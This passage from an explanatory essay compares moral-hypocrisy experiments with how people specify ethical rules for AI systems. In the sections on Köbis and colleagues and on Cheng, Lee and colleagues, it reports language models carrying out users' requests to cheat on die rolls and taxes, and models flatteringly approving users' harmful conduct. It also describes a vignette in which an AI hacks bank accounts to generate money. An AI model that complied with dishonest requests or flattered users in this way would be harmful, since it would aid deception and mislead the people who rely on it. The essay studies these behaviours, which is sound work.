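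Of the 390 principals, 55 (14%) asked the machine for full cheating. By a rough calculation, about 13% of all principals would get it from an agent that obeys 95% of the time, but fewer than 6% would from one that obeys 40% of the time, even though the principals are no more honest in the second case. A human agent with scruples therefore acts a little like a binding coin, since the principal can no longer be sure of getting the selfish result.

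The researchers tried to make the models refuse by adding one of three messages: a general reminder that dishonesty is wrong, a statement that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright prohibition on misreporting. They put each message either in the background instructions that a developer normally writes or at the end of the principal's request. GPT-4 mostly refused to cheat after any of the messages. The other three models mostly kept cheating unless the prohibition came at the end of the request. All four models date from 2023 or 2024, so the compliance rates may be a poor guide to current systems. The practical difficulty will probably last longer, because somebody has to foresee each kind of cheating to prohibit it, and a principal who wants to cheat has no reason to help.

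A principal can also avoid giving any instruction by choosing an agent that is already dishonest. In a supplementary study, participants chose between agents after seeing how each had reported past rolls. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. The principals in Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's experiment likewise tended to choose the human agents who gave away the least.

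### A tax that goes to charity

Lying about a die roll takes money only from the research budget, so in Study 4 cheating took money from a charity. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to report their income and pay a 35% tax on it to the Red Cross. They kept any undeclared income untaxed.

Principals asked human agents to declare 85.0% of the income on average, and machine agents 82.9%. The gap is statistically reliable but small, and outside raters who read the instructions noticed no difference. Machines carried out about 60% of the requests for full cheating, a smaller share than in the die-roll task. Köbis and colleagues suggest that mentioning tax made the models more cautious, because tax evasion is widely known to be wrong.

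After Studies 3 and 4, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. Most of those who had asked for cheating said so too, so few of them seem to have valued the machine as a way to distance themselves from the cheating.

### Dishonest, but not yet hypocritical

None of the procedures that Köbis and colleagues describe asked participants to state a principle before instructing the machine. Batson's coin flippers at least used a procedure that looked fair. A participant who turns a dial to "maximize profit" has cheated, or had a machine cheat for her, but she has not claimed to be fair or honest, so her behavior is not moral hypocrisy by Batson's definition.

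There is reason to think that most participants held the standard they broke. Study 1 assigned people to groups at random, so the group that set goals should have contained about as many people who believed in honest reporting as the group that reported for themselves, 95% of whom were honest. But the computer had a record of the rolls, so those people may have been honest out of caution as much as principle.

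In the tax study, participants rated their support for the Red Cross at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and some then asked an agent to withhold money from it. This comes closer to violating a professed value, but a person can support a charity and still resent a compulsory 35% donation.

In Study 3, principals labelled about 10% of their written instructions as requests for partial cheating, while independent human raters put the figure at 25%. The gap could reflect self-deception, with principals failing to notice how dishonest their requests were, or the raters may have been suspicious of vague wording. GPT-4 classified the same instructions and found only 8%, which suggests the second explanation may be right. Principals who asked for as much cheating as possible mostly labelled their instructions correctly, and this is close to the opposite of hypocrisy because they were admitting to a researcher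 that they had asked for cheating.

An experimenter could look for hypocrisy by asking people how an agent *ought* to report the rolls before showing them the dial. Some would presumably turn it towards profit anyway. The question might also change what they do, as Sie suspects the talk of fairness did in Batson's laboratory, so the study would need another group that was not asked.

### People who train an AI to be fair

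Not every experiment of this kind makes people look worse. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game. Participants received 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. They could accept each offer or reject it and leave both players with nothing. Half of the offers supposedly came from an AI and half from another person. Some participants knew that their answers would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

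Those 110 people rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the 103 who had heard nothing about training. The 110 might have been acting out of self-interest, since a fairer AI would make them better offers later. So the second experiment added people whose answers would train an AI that only others would meet. These people rejected unfair offers as often as those who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than people who weren't training one.

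Participants gave up money so that a machine would treat strangers fairly, which looks like integrity, but they gave up very little. The researchers paid out 5% of one round chosen at random from 24, so rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, an expected cost of less than a cent. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less willing to sacrifice larger sums, and that participants who trained an AI for others may have expected others to do the same for them.

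Everyone training an AI also saw a picture of a webcam on every round, as a reminder, and the comparison group did not. Like the pictures of watching eyes, the webcam may have made people feel observed, which could explain some of the extra fairness.

Rejecting a bad offer also differs from giving up a good task. The participants here were being treated unfairly, and most people resent a bad offer whether or not a machine is learning from them. Batson's participants had the advantage and could keep it. A principal who trains an AI to refuse $2 out of $10 on her behalf has shown that she dislikes being treated unfairly, but this is weak evidence of how she would train it to divide money she controls.

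Later work found that the change lasts. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies with the same game. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from Washington University in St. Louis. The article also reports that people kept choosing more fairly even after they learned that their decisions no longer trained anything. If they had been fair only to teach the machine, they should have stopped at that point. The training sessions may have left them with a habit of rejecting low offers, or with a stronger sense that low offers are wrong.

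In a follow-up, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own, in a later session. Teaching it to accept low offers would have let them keep more of the money in that session, and accepting low offers also paid better at the time. They rejected unfair offers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that people training an AI rely on intuition and don't stop to work out what would pay. Intuition is a less flattering explanation than principle, but these participants clearly weren't training the AI to serve their own selfish interests.

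The results may differ from those with the dial because participants in the ultimatum game decided on one offer at a time, and each rejection was an obvious act of fairness that cost them almost nothing. With the dial, participants chose one general setting, and they could choose a profitable one without any mention of lying.

Programming an agent in advance can also make people behave better than deciding directly. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this for a game in which members of a group pay into a common fund and risk losing their money if the fund falls short. Someone who programs an agent has to decide how generous to be before she sees what the others do. She may find it easier to keep to a fair plan when she can't abandon it halfway, as with a binding coin flip.

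The same paper cites evidence that people behave worse when they deal with a machine. In an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, people cheated about three times as much when reporting to a machine as when reporting to a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. According to Treiman and colleagues, participants had to report coin tosses, a task much like the private coin.

### Assistants that approve of the user

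The participants in these experiments had to find their own excuses, but a chat assistant may supply one to people who ask it about a quarrel with a friend.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how often 11 language models approve of what a user has done. Sycophancy here means excessive agreement or flattery. On ordinary requests for advice, the models approved of the user's action 48% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Voters had decided against the writer in every post, but the models on average sided with the writer in 51% of them. The models also approved of 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about when one sent documents or copying a supervisor's signature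 onto new work.

The 51% figure somewhat overstates the problem. The researchers chose posts that the voters had condemned, so the human approval rate was zero by design, and a second group of people would surely have disagreed with some of the verdicts. Still, it is hard to believe that the voters were wrong half the time. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, and newer models may approve less often.

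Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how approval affects the person who receives it. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved of their conduct or did not. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight turns with either an approving or a non-approving version of an AI model. Those who talked to the approving version felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, by about half a point. The effects in the imagined conflicts were about two to three times as large.

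| Experiment | Felt more in the right | Less willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the style of the reply | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | 43% | 21% |
| Own conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

Neither a warm, human-sounding style nor telling participants that the reply came from an AI made a detectable difference to these effects. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected. The experiments compared approving replies with replies that didn't approve, so they can't show whether approval made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. They also measured what participants said they were willing to do, without checking whether they apologised.

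An approving assistant could make it easier for people to avoid comparing their conduct with their standards, as Batson thinks they tend to do. Someone who asks an assistant whether she was wrong is inviting that comparison, and an approving answer ends it. An exploratory analysis in the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), found that approving replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. That may matter because imagining the other person's feelings made some of Batson's participants more generous.

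Participants also rated the approving replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train models on such ratings, users are specifying the assistant's conduct without writing a rule, rather like the participants who picked a dataset. The comparison is loose, because the people who picked the dishonest dataset could see what was in it, while a user who rates a comforting answer isn't choosing anything for other users.

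Advice can also protect people from punishment. Leib and colleagues let evaluators spend their own money to punish real people who had made selfish choices after reading advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. Evaluators punished selfishness less when the advice had encouraged it, and more when the advice had been to act generously. They punished people equally whether the advice came from an AI or a person, although they held people more responsible for following an AI. So a person who wants to act selfishly has two reasons to prefer an assistant that encourages it, because she feels better about her choice and others punish her less.

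### Choosing a moral agent and paying for it

No experiment yet seems to have people write or choose an AI's ethical rules, learn that the rules have gone against them, and then decide whether to keep them. Such an experiment would come closest to a principal's position. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists as an open question whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest.

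The closest work from 2026 is the theoretical model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*. Its players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both do well if they cooperate, but each does better by defecting against a cooperator. Before playing, everyone chooses an AI agent. The moral agent can only cooperate, while the unconstrained one lets its user choose. Each player sees which agent the other has picked. Some players are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who like to cooperate with someone who cooperates back.

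A hypothetical example shows who bears the cost of the moral agent. Suppose mutual cooperation earns each player $3 and mutual defection $1, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns $5 and leaves the other with nothing. Conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation as if it paid $3 extra, make up 30% of the population. Without AI agents, they are too rare to trust that the other player will cooperate, so everyone defects and earns $1.

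Now one conditional cooperator adopts the moral agent. The 30% who share her preferences see that she is bound to cooperate, and they cooperate too. The 70% who are selfish take advantage of her. On average she earns 0.3 × $3 = $0.90, which is less than before. Counting the extra value she puts on cooperation, the outcome is worth 0.3 × $6 = $1.80 to her, which is more than before. But she earns less than her selfish neighbours, and because the model favours whoever earns more, conditional cooperators dwindle until nobody wants the moral agent.

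In this basic version, the moral agent rules out moral hypocrisy, because a selfish player who adopted it for appearances would still have to cooperate. The paper then relaxes this by supposing that the agent's safeguards occasionally fail and let the user defect. If the failures are rare enough, other cooperators still trust the agent, and it becomes more attractive to adopt than one that never fails. Its user gets nearly all the trust that a binding commitment earns and can occasionally break it. A private coin has the same appeal, but in the model the appeal comes from assumptions about payoffs, and nobody has yet measured how many real people would choose the agent that sometimes fails over the reliable one.

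## What the studies predict about people who specify ethical AI

No study has yet observed people who specify ethical AI losing out under their own rules, so predictions about them have to come from the nearest studies, which used private coin flips, economic games and machines that report die rolls. A prediction is more trustworthy the more closely the person's situation matches the one in the laboratory.

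### Matching a coin flip to a specification

A manager who tells an AI system to assign weekend shifts by lot takes much the same steps as a participant in the task-assignment dilemma.

| In the coin experiment | When a principal specifies an AI system |
|---|---|
| The participant chooses to flip a coin | The principal writes an even-handed rule |
| The coin gives the other person the positive task | The rule gives a result that costs the principal something |
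| The participant takes the positive task anyway | The principal runs the draw again, edits the rule or adds an exception |
| The participant cannot change a binding coin's result | The principal cannot change the rule, or needs someone else's consent |

A principal can also avoid the override by writing a vague rule. Suppose the manager asks for a rota that is "fair to everyone, given their responsibilities". The system may spare her from working Sunday because managers have many responsibilities. She gets the same result as an override without breaking her own rule, because she chose the vague wording before any shifts were assigned. The closest parallel in the coin experiments is flipping the coin without first deciding what heads will mean.

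Participants in Batson's experiments knew both possible results of the coin flip in advance, whereas a rule for an AI system can have results that its author didn't foresee. If the draw gives the same colleague four Sundays in a row, the manager has a good reason to change it. Counting every edit as an override would therefore make principals look worse than they are.

### How well the evidence supports each prediction

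The studies suggest that many principals will state an ethical rule, because stating one takes little effort. Online workers in Dong's study were much more willing to click on a randomiser than to get out a coin of their own, and writing a sentence about fairness is about as easy as clicking. If this is right, a fair rule is weak evidence of its author's motives, since sincere and insincere principals both have a reason to write one.

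The studies predict that people will use AI more selfishly when they can give it a vague goal than when they must write explicit rules. This prediction has the most direct support, because Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned people to instruct a machine by setting a goal or by writing rules, and far more of those who set a goal cheated. They also mention real cases in which software pursuing a general goal did harm. A rental pricing algorithm, marketed on its ability to find every opportunity to raise prices, engaged in unlawful price fixing. Ride-sharing algorithms designed to maximise profit urged drivers to move in ways that artificially raised fares. Neither case shows that anyone chose a vague goal to have an excuse.

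A vague goal may also protect its author from other people's blame. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who told an AI system to generate money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they gave the system a blame score of 78.4 and the user 45. The user's request was innocuous, and a principal who could foresee the harm would presumably get more of the blame, but outsiders often can't tell what she foresaw.

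The next two predictions depend on why people override a rule. People who plan to override it from the start should avoid rules they cannot change, while people who change their minds should accept such rules and ask for a way out after losing. The two experiments with binding coin flips had conflicting results. Most of Lönnqvist's dictators refused the binding flip, but most of Lin and Miller's participants accepted it.

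A much larger study suggests that both kinds of people are common. In *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023) had 9,323 advisers recommend one of two products to a client. Each adviser earned 15 cents for recommending a particular product and saw a piece of evidence about which was better. Some could choose whether to learn about the commission or the evidence first. Seeing the evidence first makes it harder for advisers to convince themselves that the client needs the product that pays the commission. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia assigned the order, advisers who saw the evidence first gave more honest advice.

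When advisers could choose for free whether to see the evidence or their commission first, 45% of a general online sample chose the evidence, as did 55% of a sample who said they worked in finance or law. When choosing the order cost money, 30% of advisers paid to see the evidence first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Advisers got the order they wanted only three times in four. Among advisers with a conflict of interest who got the order they wanted, those who had wanted the commission first recommended the product that paid them about 20 percentage points more often than those who had wanted the evidence first. Among those who got the other order, there was no such gap.

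A prediction that treats all principals as one type is therefore likely to be wrong. A sizeable minority will pay for a mild restraint on themselves, and a slightly larger minority will pay to avoid it. The restraint is mild because an adviser who sees the evidence first can still give bad advice. A principal who cannot edit her rule has given up more. Lai, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, registered a laboratory replication with several rounds, due to run until February 2027, which should show whether the preference lasts as participants gain experience.

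People may also refuse a binding rule for innocent reasons. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu et al., 2026) compared AI systems that advised people in a negotiation, coached them or bargained on their behalf. Letting the system bargain gave the best results, but participants were reluctant to do it. Zhu et al. attribute this to a distrust of algorithms and a wish to keep control. A manager who declines to make her rota rule final may feel the same way even about decisions in which she has nothing to gain.

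There is less evidence that people who accept a binding rule will ask to escape it. Some participants in Lin and Miller's study undid a commitment after seeing that it had gone against them, but they didn't have to ask anyone. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who accept a rule as final, and then lose because of it, will appeal if given the chance.

A general reminder to be ethical would probably have little effect. Neither moral cues nor the Ten Commandments detectably reduced private cheating, and general reminders had little effect on most of the language models that Köbis and colleagues tested. A line such as "always act ethically" in a specification is therefore a doubtful safeguard against misconduct by either the principal or the machine. Some reminders may work better, since *Mis-Nudging Morality* cites research in which moral reminders, defaults and changes to the order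 of information reduced self-serving behaviour.

| Prediction | Support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Many principals will state an even-handed rule | Good | Nobody has counted principals who do so unprompted |
| Vague goals will attract more self-serving use than explicit rules | Good | The stakes were a few cents, and one team ran the experiments |
| Some principals who lose by a rule will quietly change it | Good for coins | Untested for specifications |
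| Planned hypocrites will avoid rules they cannot change | Fair | A dislike of losing control would look the same |
| People who change their minds will accept a binding rule | Fair | Two experiments gave nearly opposite results |
| Those people will ask to lift the rule after a loss | Weak | Only indirect evidence |
| A general reminder will change little | Fair | Most coin studies could have missed a modest effect |

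### What happens to a hundred even-handed rules

If 100 principals each adopt an even-handed rule and 50 of them lose out under it, the override rates from the coin experiments roughly indicate how many of those 50 would override the rule.

| Source of the override rate | Rate | Losers who override | Principals who end up favoured | Favoured principals who overrode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian schoolchildren | 24% | 12 | 62 | 19% |
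| Defever's students | 41% | about 20 | about 70 | 29% |
| Batson's first coin experiment | 80% | 40 | 90 | 44% |

The 80% figure comes from only ten people who flipped the coin, so one of the lower rates is a better guess. One favourable result, like one winning coin flip, is little reason to suspect anyone, but 90 favourable results out of 100 would be a very good reason to suspect the group.

The example covers one decision, but an AI system usually applies a rule many times. If the rule runs for ten weeks and the principal has an even chance of losing each week, the number who override it depends on how the temptation is distributed. If the same 24 of 100 people override the rule whenever they lose, about 24 will have overridden it at least once by the end. If everybody has a 24% chance of giving in after each loss, about 72 will have. A coin experiment where each person flips once can't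 distinguish these patterns. An edit to the rule also lasts longer than an override of a coin. A manager who adds an exception for managers spares herself every later Sunday, even if she adds it in the second week.

Making the rule binding would prevent overrides, but it might also discourage people from adopting one. The binding-coin studies allow a rough comparison of these effects. In Lin and Miller's experiments, 54% of people used an optional randomiser. Out of 100 people, about 27 would then lose the draw, and fewer than 14 of those would honestly give the other person the better task. If the randomiser were binding, 62 would accept it and about 31 would have to give up the better task. Among Lönnqvist's dictators, nobody who flipped a private coin accepted a loss, while a binding coin would have made about six in 100 do so.

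On these figures, the other person does better under a binding rule in both laboratories, even the one where few people would accept it. The calculation ignores people who give away the better outcome without using a coin, and it compares experiments with different stakes. Still, it suggests that low uptake alone is not enough reason to reject binding rules, because many of the people who refuse them would have overridden a non-binding rule anyway.

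### Which instruction shows what the principal wants

When a principal overrides her own rule, the rule and her later edit point to different intentions. This is a problem for the designers of any AI system meant to do what she intends, because the system can't follow both.

There is good reason to treat the written rule as the real one, because she wrote it before she knew whom it would favour. The political philosopher John Rawls argued that people should choose principles of justice in this position, behind what he called a veil of ignorance. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea in five studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees in a group, from a field that might be rich or poor, and chose a principle for an AI assistant. The assistant could help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as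 possible for the group, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. Only some participants knew which field they had.

In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field chose to help the worst-off more often. They also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice. The researchers then gave everyone a random field and asked which principle they would choose next time. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a good field, so the principle no longer benefited them. Among these people, 66% of those who had first chosen without knowing their field kept the principle, compared with 30% of those who had known it. The gap suggests that people are more willing to stand by a rule they chose without knowing how it would affect them, though it is not surprising, because many in the second group had presumably chosen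 that principle because they were the worst-off. Weidinger and colleagues argue that such stable preferences also have more moral authority.

Most overriders in Defever's study still named a fair method as the most moral one afterwards. This also supports the written rule, because someone who thinks this has not changed her mind about what is right, and might even be glad if the system had held her to it.

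One argument for the edit is that she made it with more information. It is easy to endorse a rule before it requires a sacrifice, and people can sincerely discover that they don't want what they asked for. Rustichini and Villeval found that recipients in their dictator game, like the dictators, called smaller gifts fair after playing for real money. They doubt that this was simple learning, because views of what was fair hardly changed in the ultimatum game, but they concede that their design cannot isolate the effect of experience. The edit is also the latest instruction from the person entitled to give it, and a system that ignored such instructions whenever it classed them as lapses would take a great deal of control away from its users.

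A planned hypocrite intended all along to have a fair rule that her colleagues could see and a favourable result that they couldn't, so both arguments are wrong to assume that she meant only the rule or only the edit. A system that served her intention perfectly would help her deceive them. If some principals want this, "do what the principal intends" is not a sufficient standard for an AI system, and its designers have to decide what it owes the people whom the rule affects.

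The right response therefore depends on the manager's motive, which the system can't observe, although a few questions would narrow it down. Would she have made the same change if the draw had given her Saturday off? Would she grant the exception to a colleague who drew Sunday? Is she willing to publish the new version? The last question may be the most useful in practice, because it doesn't require anyone to judge her motives. A principal who has found a real flaw in her rule usually loses little by announcing the correction, but one who wants to appear to keep the old rule can't do that once the change is public.

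### Why a binding rule might lose its users

Binding rules could disappear even if everyone who adopted one were sincere. Wallice Ao and Jiabin Wu show how with the model in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, where players choose between a moral AI agent and an unconstrained one. In their illustration, as in the earlier example, each player earns $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns $5.

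Consider a conditional cooperator deciding whether to be the first to adopt the moral agent. If she meets someone like herself, the agent turns mutual defection, worth 1 to her, into mutual cooperation, worth 6 including the extra value she puts on it, so she gains 5. If she meets a selfish player, she gets nothing instead of 1. When a share *x* of the population are conditional cooperators, adopting is worthwhile if

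5*x* > 1 − *x*,

which means that *x* must be above one sixth. Without AI agents, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. Between one sixth and one half, then, the moral agent makes cooperation possible where it otherwise would not happen.

Suppose 30% of the population are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, about 53% of them, or 16% of the population, adopt the constrained agent. The others don't because, once some have adopted it, they can keep an unconstrained agent and cooperate only when they see that the other player is bound. Average earnings are then as follows.

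| Player | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with the moral agent | $0.90 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained agent | $1.32 |
| Selfish player | $1.64 |
| Anyone, if no agents were available | $1.00 |

Selfish players gain most from other people's commitment, and because players who earn more become more common in the model, the share of conditional cooperators falls. When that share reaches 20%, only a fifth of them adopt the moral agent. At one sixth, nobody does and everyone defects again, but the population now contains fewer cooperative people than before the agent was offered.

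The argument assumes that players see which agent the other is using but not what the other person is like. It also assumes that they meet at random, play once and can't refuse to play, and that choosing an agent costs nothing. When the model is applied to a manager or a company, the most questionable assumption is that preferences spread according to earnings, which may take generations, if it happens at all. In the model, people's values don't change within an encounter, so it doesn't describe a person who loses her scruples.

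Ao and Wu relax some of the assumptions. If players see each other's agent only 80% of the time, the moral agent is less useful, and adoption stops when conditional cooperators fall to about 21%. If the agent's safeguards fail one time in ten, it is more attractive to its users, and conditional cooperators fall to about 15.5%. The most important change lets players refuse a match after seeing the other's agent. In one equilibrium, everyone, including selfish players, then adopts the moral agent and refuses anyone without one. All earn $3, and conditional cooperators no longer decline. But other equilibria still favour selfish players, and the model doesn't guarantee that people will reach the one where everyone adopts the moral agent.

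The model predicts that binding an AI system to act ethically is likely to cost its principal money when she deals with people who haven't done the same, unless they can see that she is bound and she can also decline to deal with them. A company that gave up such a commitment might look hypocritical from outside, as if it had never meant it. In the model, though, the people who give it up did mean it but could no longer afford it.

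### Where the analogy may fail

People who specify an AI's ethics may override their own rules less often than participants overrode a private coin flip, because edits to a specification often leave a record. Köbis and colleagues note that instructing a machine may leave more evidence than instructing a person. But records deter people only if somebody reads them and cares. In the bargaining games of Lönnqvist and colleagues, players who could check the result of a coin flip punished an unfair offer blamed on it no more often than players who could not.

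Repeated use could make people override the system more often or less often. A principal who sees every result may be tempted to override it each time, while one who sets a rule and stops looking may never be tempted. Han and colleagues describe delegating to an agent as a form of commitment because people can't change course in the middle of a game in response to what others do. The override rate may therefore depend on how often the system reports to its principal, which no coin experiment has varied.

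Unlike a lone participant in an experiment, an organisation usually has several people write, approve and read a specification. Colleagues may catch a self-serving edit, or they may share the blame for it, as the two-dictator games suggest. In INSEAD Knowledge, Lin describes a company that starts recycling and stops when the cost goes up. She thinks its good intentions may have been real, but that somebody has to hold it to them. AI developers also bind their customers to some extent. Ao and Wu point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models include some that developers and users cannot override, and that Anthropic's include "hard constraints". For customers, these rules work like a binding coin, but the AI developer can rewrite them.

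The prizes in the coin experiments were small, but larger stakes might not lead to more overriding. When Saccardo and Serra-Garcia reduced what advisers could gain by fooling themselves, only 13% asked to see the commission first, but raising the gain above its original level did not increase that share by a similar amount. A principal deciding who gets promoted or which customers get loans has more to gain from an override than anyone in these studies, and more to lose if others find out.

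An AI system may also refuse an override. Refusals are likely to reduce flagrant overrides, such as hiding taxable income, more than minor ones, but most of the overrides in this analogy would be minor. A manager's instruction to exempt her from Sunday shifts is ordinary, and a system could not detect a problem without information about her reasons.

*For Me or Against Me?* found that people reacted less negatively to unfavourable decisions from an AI than from a human, because they thought the AI was fairer. A manager might therefore resent being assigned Sunday less if an AI system made the decision than if a colleague did. But she might react differently if she could change the rule behind the decision.

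### The missing experiment

A better test would have the same people write a rule, lose by it and get a chance to change it. Weidinger and colleagues came closest. About a third of the people who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off dropped that principle when it stopped favouring them, which is within the range of override rates in the larger studies of ordinary coins. But the second choice was hypothetical, everyone received the maximum bonus in the end, and participants couldn't keep the principle in public while escaping it in private. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) had people program agents for a group game with a "surprise restart", which suggests another way to bring participants back to a decision they thought they had finished.

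The new experiment could run in five steps.

1. Participants say which ways of dividing a pleasant paid task and a dull one are fair. Half of them skip this step, because asking about fairness may change what people do.
2. Each participant writes or chooses a rule by which an AI system will divide the tasks between the participant and a real stranger. The choices include a random draw, giving the better task to either person outright, and a general goal such as "be fair to both of us".
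3. Before the draw, the researchers tell some participants that the rule is final and others that they can revise it. A third group can pay a small sum for the version they prefer, and the researchers honour that choice three times in four, as Saccardo and Serra-Garcia did.
4. The system applies the rule. Participants who can revise it may privately keep the result, run the draw again, add an exception or rewrite the rule. Those with a final rule may ask the researchers to lift it.
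5. At least a week later, participants say again which divisions are fair. Rustichini and Villeval asked for a range of fair shares instead of a single figure, partly because people find it harder to remember and repeat the ends of a range.

The computer would record who had lost, so the researchers wouldn't need to estimate overrides from the number of wins. A fair draw would also produce winners, whose edits show how often people change a rule for reasons other than losing. Rigging the draw so that everybody lost, as in *When Fast Thinking Meets Bad Emotion*, would give twice as many losers for the same money but remove that comparison.

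The experiment would also need spectators, who write a rule for two strangers, see the result and may then change the rule. Spectators have nothing to gain, so their edits show how often people change a rule just because they reconsider it after seeing the result. If spectators changed their rules as often as losers did, most edits would look like ordinary corrections, and the analogy with the coin would be doubtful.

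| What researchers might see | If people plan to look fair | If people change their minds after losing | If people correct a bad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a final rule before the draw | Rare | Common | Common, if they trust the rule |
| Revising the rule after losing | Common | Common | Common |
| Revising the rule after winning | Rare | Rare | Common |
| Revising the rule as a spectator | Rare | Rare | Common |
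| Asking to lift a final rule after losing | Rare, since few accept one | Common | Common |

This would take more people than most of the coin studies had. To have a good chance of telling a 20% revision rate from a 40% one, researchers would need about 80 losers in each group. That means each group needs about 160 people who adopt an even-handed rule, or 320 participants if only half adopt one. Four groups would need about 1,300 people, roughly as many as Dong's three studies together.

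It would also be worth telling half of the participants with a revisable rule that the stranger will see every version of it, and the other half that the stranger will see only the first. If far fewer people revised the rule when the stranger could see the changes, a published record of edits might keep many principals to their rules without making the rules binding.
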